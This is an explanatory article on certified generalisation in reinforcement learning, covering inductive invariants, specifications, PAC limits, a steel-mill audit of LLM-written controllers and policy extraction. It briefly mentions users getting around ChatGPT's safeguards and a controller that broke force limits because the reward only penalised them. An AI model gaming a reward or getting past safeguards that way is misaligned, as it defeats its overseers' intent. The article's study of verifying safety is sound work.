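# Certified generalisation in reinforcement learning: synthesising policies with guarantees beyond the tested states

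## Why passing tests does not settle untested situations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. The agent might steer a car, balance a robot or play a video game. Engineers usually evaluate a trained agent by running it many times and reporting its average score. Those runs cover only some situations, and an agent in daily use will sooner or later meet one that they missed. Certified generalisation is the attempt to close this gap by building the agent's rule for choosing actions in a form that allows proofs about untested situations.

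### States, actions and policies

A state is a full description of the system at one moment. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. An action is a choice available to the agent, here a push to the left or right. The transition function gives the next state from the current state and action. In some systems the next state depends partly on chance, but in the examples below the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A reward is a number attached to each step, and the return is the total reward over a run.

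A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A neural policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) trained a network to balance a pendulum whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. With hidden layers of 240 and 200 units, the network has nearly fifty thousand weights. They also constructed a programmatic policy for the same pendulum, a short program that multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, then adds the two results.

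### Two policies with identical test results

An even smaller system is enough to show the problem. Let the state be a single number x, the distance by which something has drifted from where it should be, and let the transition be

x' = 1.2x + a

where a is the action and x' the next state. Without any action the drift grows by a fifth at every step. Runs may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1 (the bars mean size regardless of sign), and any state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe.

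Take first the proportional policy, a = −0.7x. Substituting it into the transition gives x' = 0.5x, so the drift halves at every step. From this one can prove safety for every start and for all time without running anything. The proof uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions, which Zhu and colleagues label safe, init and induction:

- the set contains no unsafe state;
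- it contains every starting state;
- from any state in the set, the policy leads to another state in the set.

The set |x| ≤ 1 qualifies because it is exactly the set of starting states, it contains no unsafe states (|x| ≥ 2), and halving any x in the set gives another value in the set. The system therefore never leaves the set, so it never becomes unsafe.

A patchy policy outputs −0.7x when x is 0, ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and so on, halving each time, and outputs 0 everywhere else. If the system starts at 1, it moves to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the two policies agree at every value it reaches. They therefore behave identically in any test that starts at ±1, however long it runs. If the system starts at 0.6 under the patchy policy, it passes through 0.72, 0.864, 1.037, 1.244, 1.493 and 1.792, then reaches 2.150 at the seventh step, which is unsafe.

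A careful tester would not start every run at ±1. The patchy policy fails from almost every start, so a handful of long runs from random starts would expose it. But random testing can miss a policy that fails rarely.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined six cart-pole policies in the form of decision trees, which select an action through nested yes-or-no questions about the state. They chose policies that averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 runs. The reward counts every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its permitted area, so a high score should indicate safety. The researchers then calculated, step by step, sets enclosing every state the system could reach from any permitted start. They could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped at step 27.

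A proof can fail even when the policy works, because the enclosing sets are slightly too large and the calculation sometimes runs out of memory. So König and colleagues also searched for real failures, and found them for two of the six trees. One of these trees fails before step 200 from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a start that leads to failure.

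### Two meanings of "inductive"

"Inductive" has two meanings in this field. In the older sense, which Seshia (2012) sets out in *Sciduction*, induction infers a general law from particular instances, so its conclusions are at best probable. The other sense is mathematical induction, which proves that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it, and concludes that it always holds. Despite its name, this is deduction, so the conclusion is certain if the premises are true. "Inductive synthesis", the construction of a program from examples of the wanted behaviour, uses the word in the first sense, while "inductive invariant" uses it in the second.

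The patchy policy shows how inference from examples can go wrong. If a learner has a record of good actions at 1, 1/2, 1/4 and the rest of the series, the proportional and patchy policies fit that record equally well. Seshia, drawing on Tom Mitchell's machine-learning textbook, explains that a learner with no prior assumptions will find something that fits its examples but does not generalise beyond them. The remedy is to restrict the candidates in advance, using what Seshia calls a structure hypothesis. If only rules of the form a = kx are allowed, a single example (action −0.7 at x = 1) fixes k, and therefore the action in every state.

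The restriction makes the learner generalise, but it may still learn the wrong rule. If the one example had been a = −0.1 at x = 1, the same learner would have returned a = −0.1x. The next state would then be x' = 1.1x, and a run from x = 1 would become unsafe at the eighth step. Deduction can identify the good rules. With a = kx, the next state is (1.2 + k)x, so |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant exactly when k is between −2.2 and −0.2, inclusive.

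Synthesis joins the two kinds of induction in a loop. A learner proposes a program from examples, and a checker tries to prove it safe. If the proof fails, the learner uses the failing case to make its next attempt. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the examples are the actions of a trained neural policy, and the checker looks for an inductive invariant expressed as a polynomial inequality (a barrier certificate). If the invariant does not cover all the starting states, the loop picks one outside it and constructs another rule for that region. Seshia points out that invariants also have to be found, so learning from examples can help with the proof as well as the program. A bad guess only wastes time, as long as the checker tests all three conditions before anyone relies on the result.

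### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Certified" and "guaranteed" can mean four different things: a proof for all states of a model, a proof for all members of a task family, a bound on the probability of failure under some distribution, or a record of tests.

The proof for the proportional policy covers infinitely many starting states and unlimited time. Testing can do neither. But the proof applies to the real system only if the model's equation is accurate. If the true growth factor were 1.75 instead of 1.2, the same policy would give x' = 1.05x, and a run from 1 would become unsafe at the fifteenth step. The guarantee depends just as much on which starts are permitted. The *patchy* policy can be proved safe forever from ±1, using 0, ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and so on as the inductive invariant, but that proof doesn't cover starts outside this set.

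The length of time also matters. The patchy policy is provably safe for three steps from every start with |x| ≤ 1, because growing by a fifth three times multiplies the drift by only 1.728. Starting from 0.98, it fails at the fourth step. The cart-pole proof in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) covers only the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the motion, although the policy's test runs lasted 200 steps. König and colleagues could prove safety for ten steps for all six of their trees, including the two with known failures.

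A task family is a set of tasks, often infinite, that differ by some rule. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) defines one kind by a first task and an update rule that moves the starting region, the goal or both to produce the next. For the drifting system, let task n permit starts with |x| ≤ n and count |x| ≥ 2n as unsafe. The proportional policy solves every task in this family, and one proof with n left as a symbol covers them all. If the motor cannot deliver an action larger than 5 in either direction, the invariant |x| ≤ n still holds for n = 1 to 25. But at n = 26, a run that starts at x = 26 moves to 26.2, and x keeps growing until it is unsafe at the nineteenth step. Separate, correct proofs for the first 25 tasks would not have revealed this failure.

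A probability bound applies to a particular distribution of starts or tasks, and it can change completely when the distribution does. The patchy policy fails with probability zero if a coin toss picks between starts of 1 and −1, but it eventually fails with probability one if starts come uniformly from the whole range between them. Bounds calculated from test runs also carry a confidence level, since the sample may have been lucky. König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for safety-critical uses. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and for many machines 12 failures in 100 million runs would be tolerable. The more serious worry is whether the machine will face the same distribution in use as the one used to calculate the bound.

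The weakest claim is an observation from tests, which covers only the runs that took place. According to Subramanian and colleagues, current practice is to judge whether an agent generalises by running it on many unseen tasks and counting the successes. Their alternative shows how easy it is to confuse the four claims. They train a network to compute what they call a certificate of correct generalization, a function of the state and the task number. Its value must fall at every step towards the goal, stay non-negative in safe states along the way, and be negative in unsafe ones. They prove that if such a function exists for a set of demonstration runs, all those runs reach their goals safely.

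The demonstrations come from the first four or five tasks of a family, though, and one could see whether a recorded run reached its goal by looking at it. For unseen tasks, Subramanian and colleagues run the agent and count the states where the conditions break. Agents with fewer violations also solved more of the 6 or 15 unseen tasks. The count is therefore a useful diagnostic, especially since the violations mark the steps where progress stopped, but it is still a score from test runs.

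### Why a readable policy is not a certified one

Programmatic policies are attractive partly because a person can read them, but being able to read a policy is not enough to establish that it is safe. The patchy policy takes one sentence to state, and the rule a = −0.1x, which is unsafe, is even shorter. A reader can work out from the program which action the policy takes in a given state, but safety also depends on how the environment responds to each of hundreds of such actions, which the program does not specify.

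Bastani and colleagues encountered this problem in a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a bouncing ball in play. They trained a neural policy and extracted from it a decision tree with 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in their test runs. They then gave the tree and the equations of the game to Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical and arithmetical constraints. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. By examining this case by hand, the researchers found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and they added one node at the top to override it. (Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked.) A second check proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays above a minimum.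 The proof again uses mathematical induction. A ball that starts in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, so it keeps returning indefinitely.

Small policies can also fail in untested states. One of the two cart-pole trees with known failures is only three questions deep, so it has at most eight possible outcomes. Zhu and colleagues' method produced two even shorter rules for the Duffing oscillator, a spring-like system with position x and velocity y: a = 0.39x − 1.41y and a = 0.88x − 2.34y. Nobody could tell from the coefficients which starting states each rule can handle. They report that neither rule alone keeps the system safe from every start, although the direct evidence is a gap in the proof, since the first rule's invariant leaves out the start x = 2.249, y = 2. A program that switches between the rules, according to which invariant contains the current state, is provably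 safe from all the starts.

A simple form does make a policy manageable for a checker. A decision tree of this kind divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each, so a checker can follow whole boxes of states forward at once. The proof still has to be done, and it applies only to the program that was checked. Zhu and colleagues warn that a safety proof for a program does not carry over to the network it imitates, since the network may behave in ways the program does not capture. A fault in the program may also be absent from the network. In toy Pong, the extracted tree lost from a starting state that the original network handled, though Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other losing starts.

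## Stating what is to be guaranteed

A proof establishes only that the policy meets a specification of what it must do or avoid, and from which starting states. The specification comes with an environment model, which describes mathematically how states change under actions. People choose both, and a bad choice of either can make a correct proof nearly useless.

### Safety and progress

The first choice is which starting states to cover. Zhu and colleagues let their pendulum start at any angle between −20° and 20°, with the angular velocity in the same range. A pendulum released at 25° is outside the specification, although the invariant may happen to include it. The second choice is which states count as unsafe, here those where the angle or the velocity reaches 90° in either direction. Zhu and colleagues want the pendulum never to fall, and they use these limits, which they describe as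 rather conservative, as a proxy for falling. Widening the unsafe set adds margin against harm but also rules out policies that would have worked.

A specification made of these two sets requires only safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and not progress, meaning that the task gets done. In the drifting system from the previous section, x' = 1.2x + a, the rule a = −0.2x gives x' = x, so a run that starts at 1 stays at 1 forever. This policy is provably safe but makes no progress. To exclude it, the specification needs a goal, for example that every run must reach |x| ≤ 0.1. The proportional policy, a = −0.7x, halves x at each step and meets this goal within four steps from any permitted start.

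Researchers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole runs that uses operators such as "always" and "eventually". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) translate three standard control tasks into this logic. The requirement is "always up" for cart-pole, "eventually at the goal" for a car that must climb out of a valley, and "eventually always up" for a pendulum that starts hanging down.

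Whether a run can settle a guarantee depends on the guarantee's time horizon. One unsafe state disproves "always safe", but no finite run can prove that it will hold forever. A finite run can prove that a goal is "eventually" reached, but can't disprove it, because the goal may still be reached later. If the guarantee has a deadline of, say, 100 steps, an observer can settle either question by then. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, by Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues, takes this approach. It uses the specification language Spectrl, in which "achieve" introduces a progress goal and "ensuring" adds a safety condition. Both apply to runs of finite length, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the run ends.

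### How much error a proof tolerates

Real systems also receive pushes that no one can predict, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. A specification handles these as a disturbance d, an unknown quantity with a stated maximum size. Under the proportional policy, the drifting system becomes

x' = 0.5x + d

If |x| ≤ 1, then |0.5x| ≤ 0.5, so |x'| ≤ 1 whenever |d| ≤ 0.5. The proof holds even if the disturbance d changes at every step or an opponent chooses it.

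The same slack absorbs errors in the environment model. If the true growth factor is g instead of 1.2, the next state is (g − 0.7)x, and |x| ≤ 1 remains an inductive invariant for any g from −0.3 to 1.7. The upper limit is 0.5 above the modelled factor, which matches the limit on the disturbance, because an error of 0.5 in the factor adds 0.5x to the next state, and this is at most 0.5 in magnitude when |x| ≤ 1. The two kinds of error share the same slack. If the true factor is 1.5, for example, the next state is 0.8x + d, and the proof holds only for |d| ≤ 0.2.

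A different invariant allows larger disturbances. The set |x| < 2, which contains every safe state, is an inductive invariant for any |d| ≤ 1, twice the earlier limit. Above that limit, the system can actually become unsafe. For example, with a constant disturbance of 1.1, a run from x = 1 passes through 1.6 and 1.9 and becomes unsafe at the third step.

Progress fails under much smaller disturbances than safety does. Under a constant disturbance d, the state settles towards 2d instead of 0. With d = 0.5, a run that starts at 1 stays at 1, so it is safe but never reaches |x| ≤ 0.1. Reaching the goal is guaranteed only if the disturbance stays below 0.05 in size, a tenth of what the safety proof allows. A claim that a policy "tolerates disturbances" could therefore refer to either property, and readers should check which one is meant.

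Some model errors come from the mathematical simplifications that make a proof possible. A pendulum moves continuously, but its digital controller acts at fixed intervals. Zhu and colleagues assume that the action stays constant within each interval. They illustrate the step from one state to the next with Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the interval. The method ignores any change in the rate during the interval.

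For example, suppose the drifting system actually obeys the continuous equation dx/dt = x + u, and the controller sets u = −3.5x at the start of each interval. With intervals of 0.2 seconds, Euler's method gives exactly the model used so far, x' = 0.5x. The exact solution is about x' = 0.45x, and the difference is harmless. With intervals of 0.7 seconds, Euler's method gives x' = −0.75x, so we can still prove that |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant of the model. But the exact solution is now about x' = −1.53x. A run from x = 1 goes to −1.53 and then to 2.35, so the real system is unsafe after two steps.

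Polynomial approximation is another source of error. The solvers that look for invariants often need polynomial equations, but a pendulum's motion involves the sine of its angle. Zhu and colleagues replace such terms with Taylor expansions, which are polynomials that match a function closely near one point. If the expansion of the sine stops at the cubic term, the error at 20° is about one part in 10,000, but at 90° the approximation is 7.5% too low. This error is dangerous because it understates the pull of gravity that topples the pendulum. The remedy for both kinds of error is to calculate how large they can get within the invariant and add that amount to the disturbance, since otherwise the proof applies only to the approximation.

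### Safe controllers that stall: the steel-rolling study

A hot rolling mill thins a heated steel slab over a series of passes. Before each pass, a controller chooses how many millimetres to take off, how long to wait, and how fast to roll. It aims for a target thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the crystals in the steel). In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write controllers for a simulated mill as short Python functions. In each round, the model proposed three strategies, selected one and turned it into code. The researchers ran the code on eight jobs and gave the model a detailed breakdown of the scores for the next round. They then audited 174 of the resulting controllers, 18 from the search that found the highest scorer and 156 from a separate campaign of 15 searches.

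The audit checked 11 requirements. Where possible, it used Z3, the constraint solver that Bastani and colleagues applied to toy Pong, to prove that a requirement held for every input within stated ranges. Otherwise, it ran the controller on 207 test inputs, 200 of them random.

| Requirement | Proved by Z3 | Refuted by Z3 | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never roll below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
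| Never exceed the mill's limit on reduction per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take off more when the slab is thicker | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Wait longer when the grain is smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Roll more slowly when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Vary the speed with force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

Z3 proved, for every controller, the three requirements that Siboni and colleagues class as safety properties, but this establishes less than the uniform success suggests. Each proof concerns a single output of the program. The proofs do not follow the slab from one pass to the next, so they contain no inductive invariant and no model of how steel behaves. The simulator also gives each controller a list of permitted reductions, which already excludes any that would exceed the mill's limit or go below the target.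 The proof shows that every reduction on this list meets the three requirements. Testing checks whether the controller picks from the list, and the simulator enforces the list in any case, so it would have been surprising if many controllers had failed.

The checker also had faults. An early version of its Python-to-Z3 translator sometimes kept an outdated value for a variable. It therefore produced invalid proofs for 63 controllers, including the highest scorer, that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. With a target of 5 mm, the highest scorer actually takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm off a 7.05 mm one. The 207 test inputs did not reveal this either. For the requirement about waiting times, the software had compared a fixed formula with itself and reported that all 174 controllers passed. After the repair, 98 passed. Siboni and colleagues found these errors by auditing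 many controllers at once and then corrected them, but a builder who saw only one controller pass might never have noticed them.

The language model's highest-scoring controller broke the mill's force and torque limits more often than a simple baseline written by the researchers. The baseline had three rules, such as always taking 80% of the permitted reduction until the slab is close to its target. On 81 jobs similar to those used in the search, the language model's controller scored 60.9 against the baseline's 46.7, mainly because it controlled temperature far better. But it broke the limits 13 times (2 for force and 11 for torque), while the baseline broke them 4 times. This doesn't contradict the audit, because the 11 requirements cover only the controller's actions, while force and torque depend on how the steel responds. The reward subtracted points for exceeding a limit but didn't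 forbid it, so a controller could make up the lost points elsewhere.

The stall appeared when Siboni and colleagues tried 42 unfamiliar jobs with thicker slabs, thinner targets or other changes. The best controller failed to finish 5 of them, and the baseline failed to finish 2. In one job, the controller had to reduce a 100 mm slab to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, leaving 3.400015 mm to remove. Its finishing rule applied only when the remaining amount was no larger than the maximum permitted reduction of 3.4 mm. Because the remainder was 0.000015 mm too large, the controller used its general rule, which set a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulated mill skips any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab didn't change, and the controller repeated the same setting at every remaining pass until the job ran out of time.

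The controller never rolled the slab too thin, so it broke no safety requirement. The proofs did not cover this job, since they assume a target between 5 and 15 mm. But the fault also exists inside that range, where the 0.7 mm reduction at 7.05 mm is too small for the mill to carry out.

Siboni and colleagues point out that the audit had no progress requirement and propose one. If at least 1 mm remains to be removed and the mill permits a reduction of 1 mm, the controller must request at least 1 mm. This requirement would have caught the stall, and Z3 could check it in the same way as the safety properties. However, it does not guarantee that the job gets done. A controller that removed exactly 1 mm per pass would satisfy it, but would remove only 25 mm of the required 98 mm in the 25 passes the simulator allows. A full progress specification must include the limit on passes, and proving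 it requires a model of what each pass does to the slab.

### What finitely many trials cannot establish

All the proofs so far start from a known environment model. In reinforcement learning, the agent often begins without one and learns from trials. The standard guarantee in this setting is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After some number of trials, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of meeting the specification is within ε of the best achievable. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

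Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can offer this guarantee for a temporal-logic goal, across all environments with finitely many states and actions, if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run has met the goal. "Up for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always up" and "eventually at the goal" do not.

Their argument uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two available actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p at each attempt, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has seen an exit, it can only guess, and the chance of seeing one in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. From this Yang and colleagues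 derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if p is one in a hundred, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

A deadline helps because it makes very rare events unimportant. If p is one in a million and the run lasts 100 steps, the probability of an exit is at most one in 10,000, so the two actions are almost equally good. Over an unlimited run, the exit is certain to happen eventually, and the choice of action determines the outcome.

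Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proving that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. They trace the problem to a lack of robustness. In one of their examples, the best policy always takes the first of two actions and stays safe with certainty. If two of the transition probabilities drop from 1 to 1 − δ, the best policy takes the second action instead, however small δ is. In the original environment, that policy is safe with probability zero. The best policy for a slightly inaccurate model can therefore be the worst for the real environment. Discounted rewards do not have this problem, which is one reason why ordinary reinforcement learning has PAC guarantees.

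Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues cite these two papers to claim that learning from formal specifications has been proven unable to offer rigorous guarantees. This claim is broader than the theorems, which rule out only a single guarantee that covers every environment and an unlimited time horizon with a number of trials fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues list several ways to give up one of these demands. A user can set a deadline or supply extra knowledge, such as the smallest transition probability in the environment. An algorithm can also report the best ε it achieved, although this may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

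More recent work guarantees only convergence in the limit, meaning that the policy approaches the best possible one as the number of trials grows without bound. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, describe this as close to the best one can hope for, and point out that the PAC guarantees for restricted classes depend on a quantity the agent cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability. Their algorithm, Quasar, learns to maximise the probability of reaching a target, and they prove that it converges even though it does not estimate the transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent cannot wander forever without reaching a final state, though a standard construction converts other environments into this form. Convergence in the limit is difficult to use for certifying a machine because it does not establish whether the policy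 learned after a million trials is good enough.

This affects how the model can be obtained, but a proof from a known model still holds. If an engineer estimates the growth factor of the drifting system from measurements, an estimate of 1.2 with an error of 0.1 is good enough, because the safety proof holds up to 1.7. The environments of Yang and colleagues have no such margin, because the whole outcome depends on an event that the agent may never have seen. The bound on disturbances can have the same problem. If a push larger than 0.5 has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, a long series of measurements could easily miss it, but over unlimited time it is certain to occur.

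### Can anyone write the specification for open-world AI?

A pendulum and a rolling mill have a few measurable quantities and well-understood physics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending the same approach to AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. A "guaranteed safe" system has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. They use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, so progress could count too. The "guarantee" can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm or, where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate with more computation.

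They argue for the proposal by pointing out the weakness of tests and by comparing AI with bridges. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

The comparison assumes that a similar theory is available for the world in which an AI system acts, which is the main point in dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible. They object to tests partly because conditions change. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. But a world model that left out this reaction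 would fail for the same reason. Overestimating is the right remedy in principle, but in the drifting system, allowing for disturbances of up to 0.5 preserved the safety proof and removed the guarantee of reaching the goal. A model that allows for everything people might do could leave a system with no provable policy except doing nothing, which is also harmful in some settings.

Writing the specification is at least as hard. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Formalising this means defining harm and causation, and they concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, learning a range of them, or defining harm separately for each context. But their summary of why advanced AI may be dangerous begins with the difficulty of specifying a task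 without leaving a large gap between what is written and what is intended, and a safety specification can have the same gap. A list of prohibitions is plausibly easier to write than a full description of good behaviour, but it can still omit something important. The steel-rolling audit had 11 requirements for a program with ten numerical inputs, and none of them required the slab to keep getting thinner.

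Discovering that omission did no damage because the slab was simulated, and one line would fix it. With an AI system that acts among people, there are fewer chances to find a missing requirement before it does damage. The results from 2026 don't solve this problem. Siboni and colleagues verified individual outputs of short programs, and Chang and Bansal's theorem covers environments whose states fit in a finite table. The most credible part of the proposal is the suggestion to define harm for a particular context, since an engineer can then list what to measure and bound the errors in the model. No one is close to writing such a list for an assistant that can send messages to anyone and run any software.

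## Turning a neural policy into a readable program

A builder who has a specification and an environment model still needs a policy that a checker can analyse. The builder usually starts with a trained neural policy as the teacher. It gives an action for any state, and a learning algorithm searches for a simple program that gives similar actions. The builder must first decide which programs to allow, because this choice limits both what the policy can do and what anyone can prove about it.

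### What each kind of program can express

| Policy class | What it can express | What a checker must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or polynomial rule | One smooth response to the state | A single formula |
| Decision tree | A constant action in each of many boxes of states | Every box |
| Switched controller | A different formula in each region | Every region, and any stored sensor readings |
| Program with loops | Repeated and counted sequences of actions | The environment's state together with the program's current line and counters |

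Linear rules are the easiest to check. Substituting one into a polynomial environment model leaves a polynomial, which suits the solvers that look for invariants. But they can't do much. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. They expect linear rules to be good enough when the program only has to keep the system safe.

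A decision tree with enough leaves can approximate very complex policies and still be fast to check. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 769 nodes for the Atari version of Pong and calculated how far a game state could change before the tree's action changed. The calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

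*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules that led a tree to an action, but a person cannot work through a deep tree unaided. Recent trees are even larger. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

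A switched controller has a formula in each region instead of a constant action. Bastani and colleagues needed one to prove that a cart-pole policy is stable, meaning that the pole settles upright rather than just not falling. Their neural policy had a perfect score but was not stable, and neither was the tree that copied it. They then used a teacher calculated from the environment model instead, and extracted a tree with two leaves, each containing a linear rule. They proved that this tree is stable under a polynomial approximation of the motion, for starts in which each of the four state variables is at most 0.03 in absolute value.

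Loops give a program memory, because its current line records where it is in a sequence of actions. In Karel, a simple programming language for a robot on a grid, the robot can perceive only whether the squares in front and on either side are clear and whether there is a marker where it stands. In an open area without markers, every square looks the same, so a tree that uses only these perceptions must choose the same action every time, and the robot either goes straight ahead or spins on the spot. A program that repeats "move, move, turn left" four times makes the robot walk in a square. State-machine policies store a similar memory as a "mode". *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that short, optimal programs with loops exist for a large class of grid worlds, but leaves algorithms for verifying such programs to future work.

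### Why copying the teacher's runs is not enough

The simplest way to imitate a teacher is to run it, record its action in each state, and fit a program to the records. This works poorly because the program's mistakes lead it to states the teacher never visited.

Suppose that the teacher for the drifting system, x' = 1.2x + a, uses a = −0.7x. If the system starts at 1, it visits 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A learner copies the teacher's actions in these states, except that it outputs −0.6 instead of −0.7 at x = 1. It outputs 0 in states for which it has no example. After the first action, the system is at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The learner has no example for this state or any that follow, so it keeps outputting 0, and the system becomes unsafe at the eighth step.

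Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound this effect. If a run lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner's error rate is ε in the states that the teacher visits, then the learner's total cost can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. Roughly, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and one mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 40 out of a maximum cost of 200. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

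Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the teacher's actions in the states that the learner visits:

1. Run the teacher and record its action in each state.
2. Train a learner on all the records so far.
3. Run the learner, and look up what the teacher would have done in each state along the way.
4. Add these actions to the records and return to step 2.

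After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the learner that did best in validation. In the drifting system, the first pass through step 3 would add the teacher's actions at 0.6 (−0.42), 0.72 (−0.504), and the other states visited before failure. A neural teacher suits this method because it can supply an action for any state with little computation.

The extra cost is now at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best policy in the chosen class on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover well enough to keep u at 1, the main term in the example falls from 40 to 0.2. But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is about T, and the bound is no better than before. The theorem also assumes that there are enough rounds and that the training error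 is measured by a strongly convex function, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

### Weighting states by the cost of a wrong action

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. A small tree cannot copy everything, so it should spend its few nodes on the states where mistakes are expensive. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues used for their trees, does this with the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the return from following the teacher throughout. VIPER gives each state the weight

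V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

which is the loss from the worst possible action.

Suppose a cart-pole dataset has 90 calm states and 10 critical ones, and the tree is so small that it must choose the same action for all of them.

| | Number of states | Q for left | Q for right | Weight of each state | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 90 |
| Critical | 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 900 |

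Counting disagreements favours "left", which matches the teacher in 90 of the 100 states. But "left" loses 90 points in each of the other 10, or 900 in total. VIPER resamples the data in proportion to the weights, so these 10 critical states make up about 91% of the new training set. A tree trained on this set outputs "right", which disagrees with the teacher in 90 states but loses only 90 points in total.

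With more than two actions, the weight can be higher than the loss from the tree's actual mistake. If the three actions in a state are worth 100, 99 and 10, the state's weight is 90, even if the tree only ever errs by choosing the second-best action, which loses 1. VIPER uses the worst case because it has to set one weight per state before the tree's mistakes are known. If the teacher's training method doesn't produce a Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action.

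The weights help keep trees small. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger with unweighted errors needed 7,967. Checking the larger tree at one state took 36 to 40 seconds.

Bastani and colleagues prove a performance bound for a version of the method that they call Q-DAgger. With J as the expected total cost (the return with its sign reversed), the bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1)

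The last term grows at most logarithmically with T. The bound no longer contains the factor u, but ε now includes the weights, so it stays small only if some policy in the class is accurate in the critical states. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the best learner from N rounds. Apart from other logarithmic factors, N must grow in proportion to W²T² log(1/δ), where W is the largest possible weighted error. If a single mistake can lose all later reward, W is about as large as T. For a 200-step task, N is then roughly 1.6 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the Pong experiment used 80 rounds.

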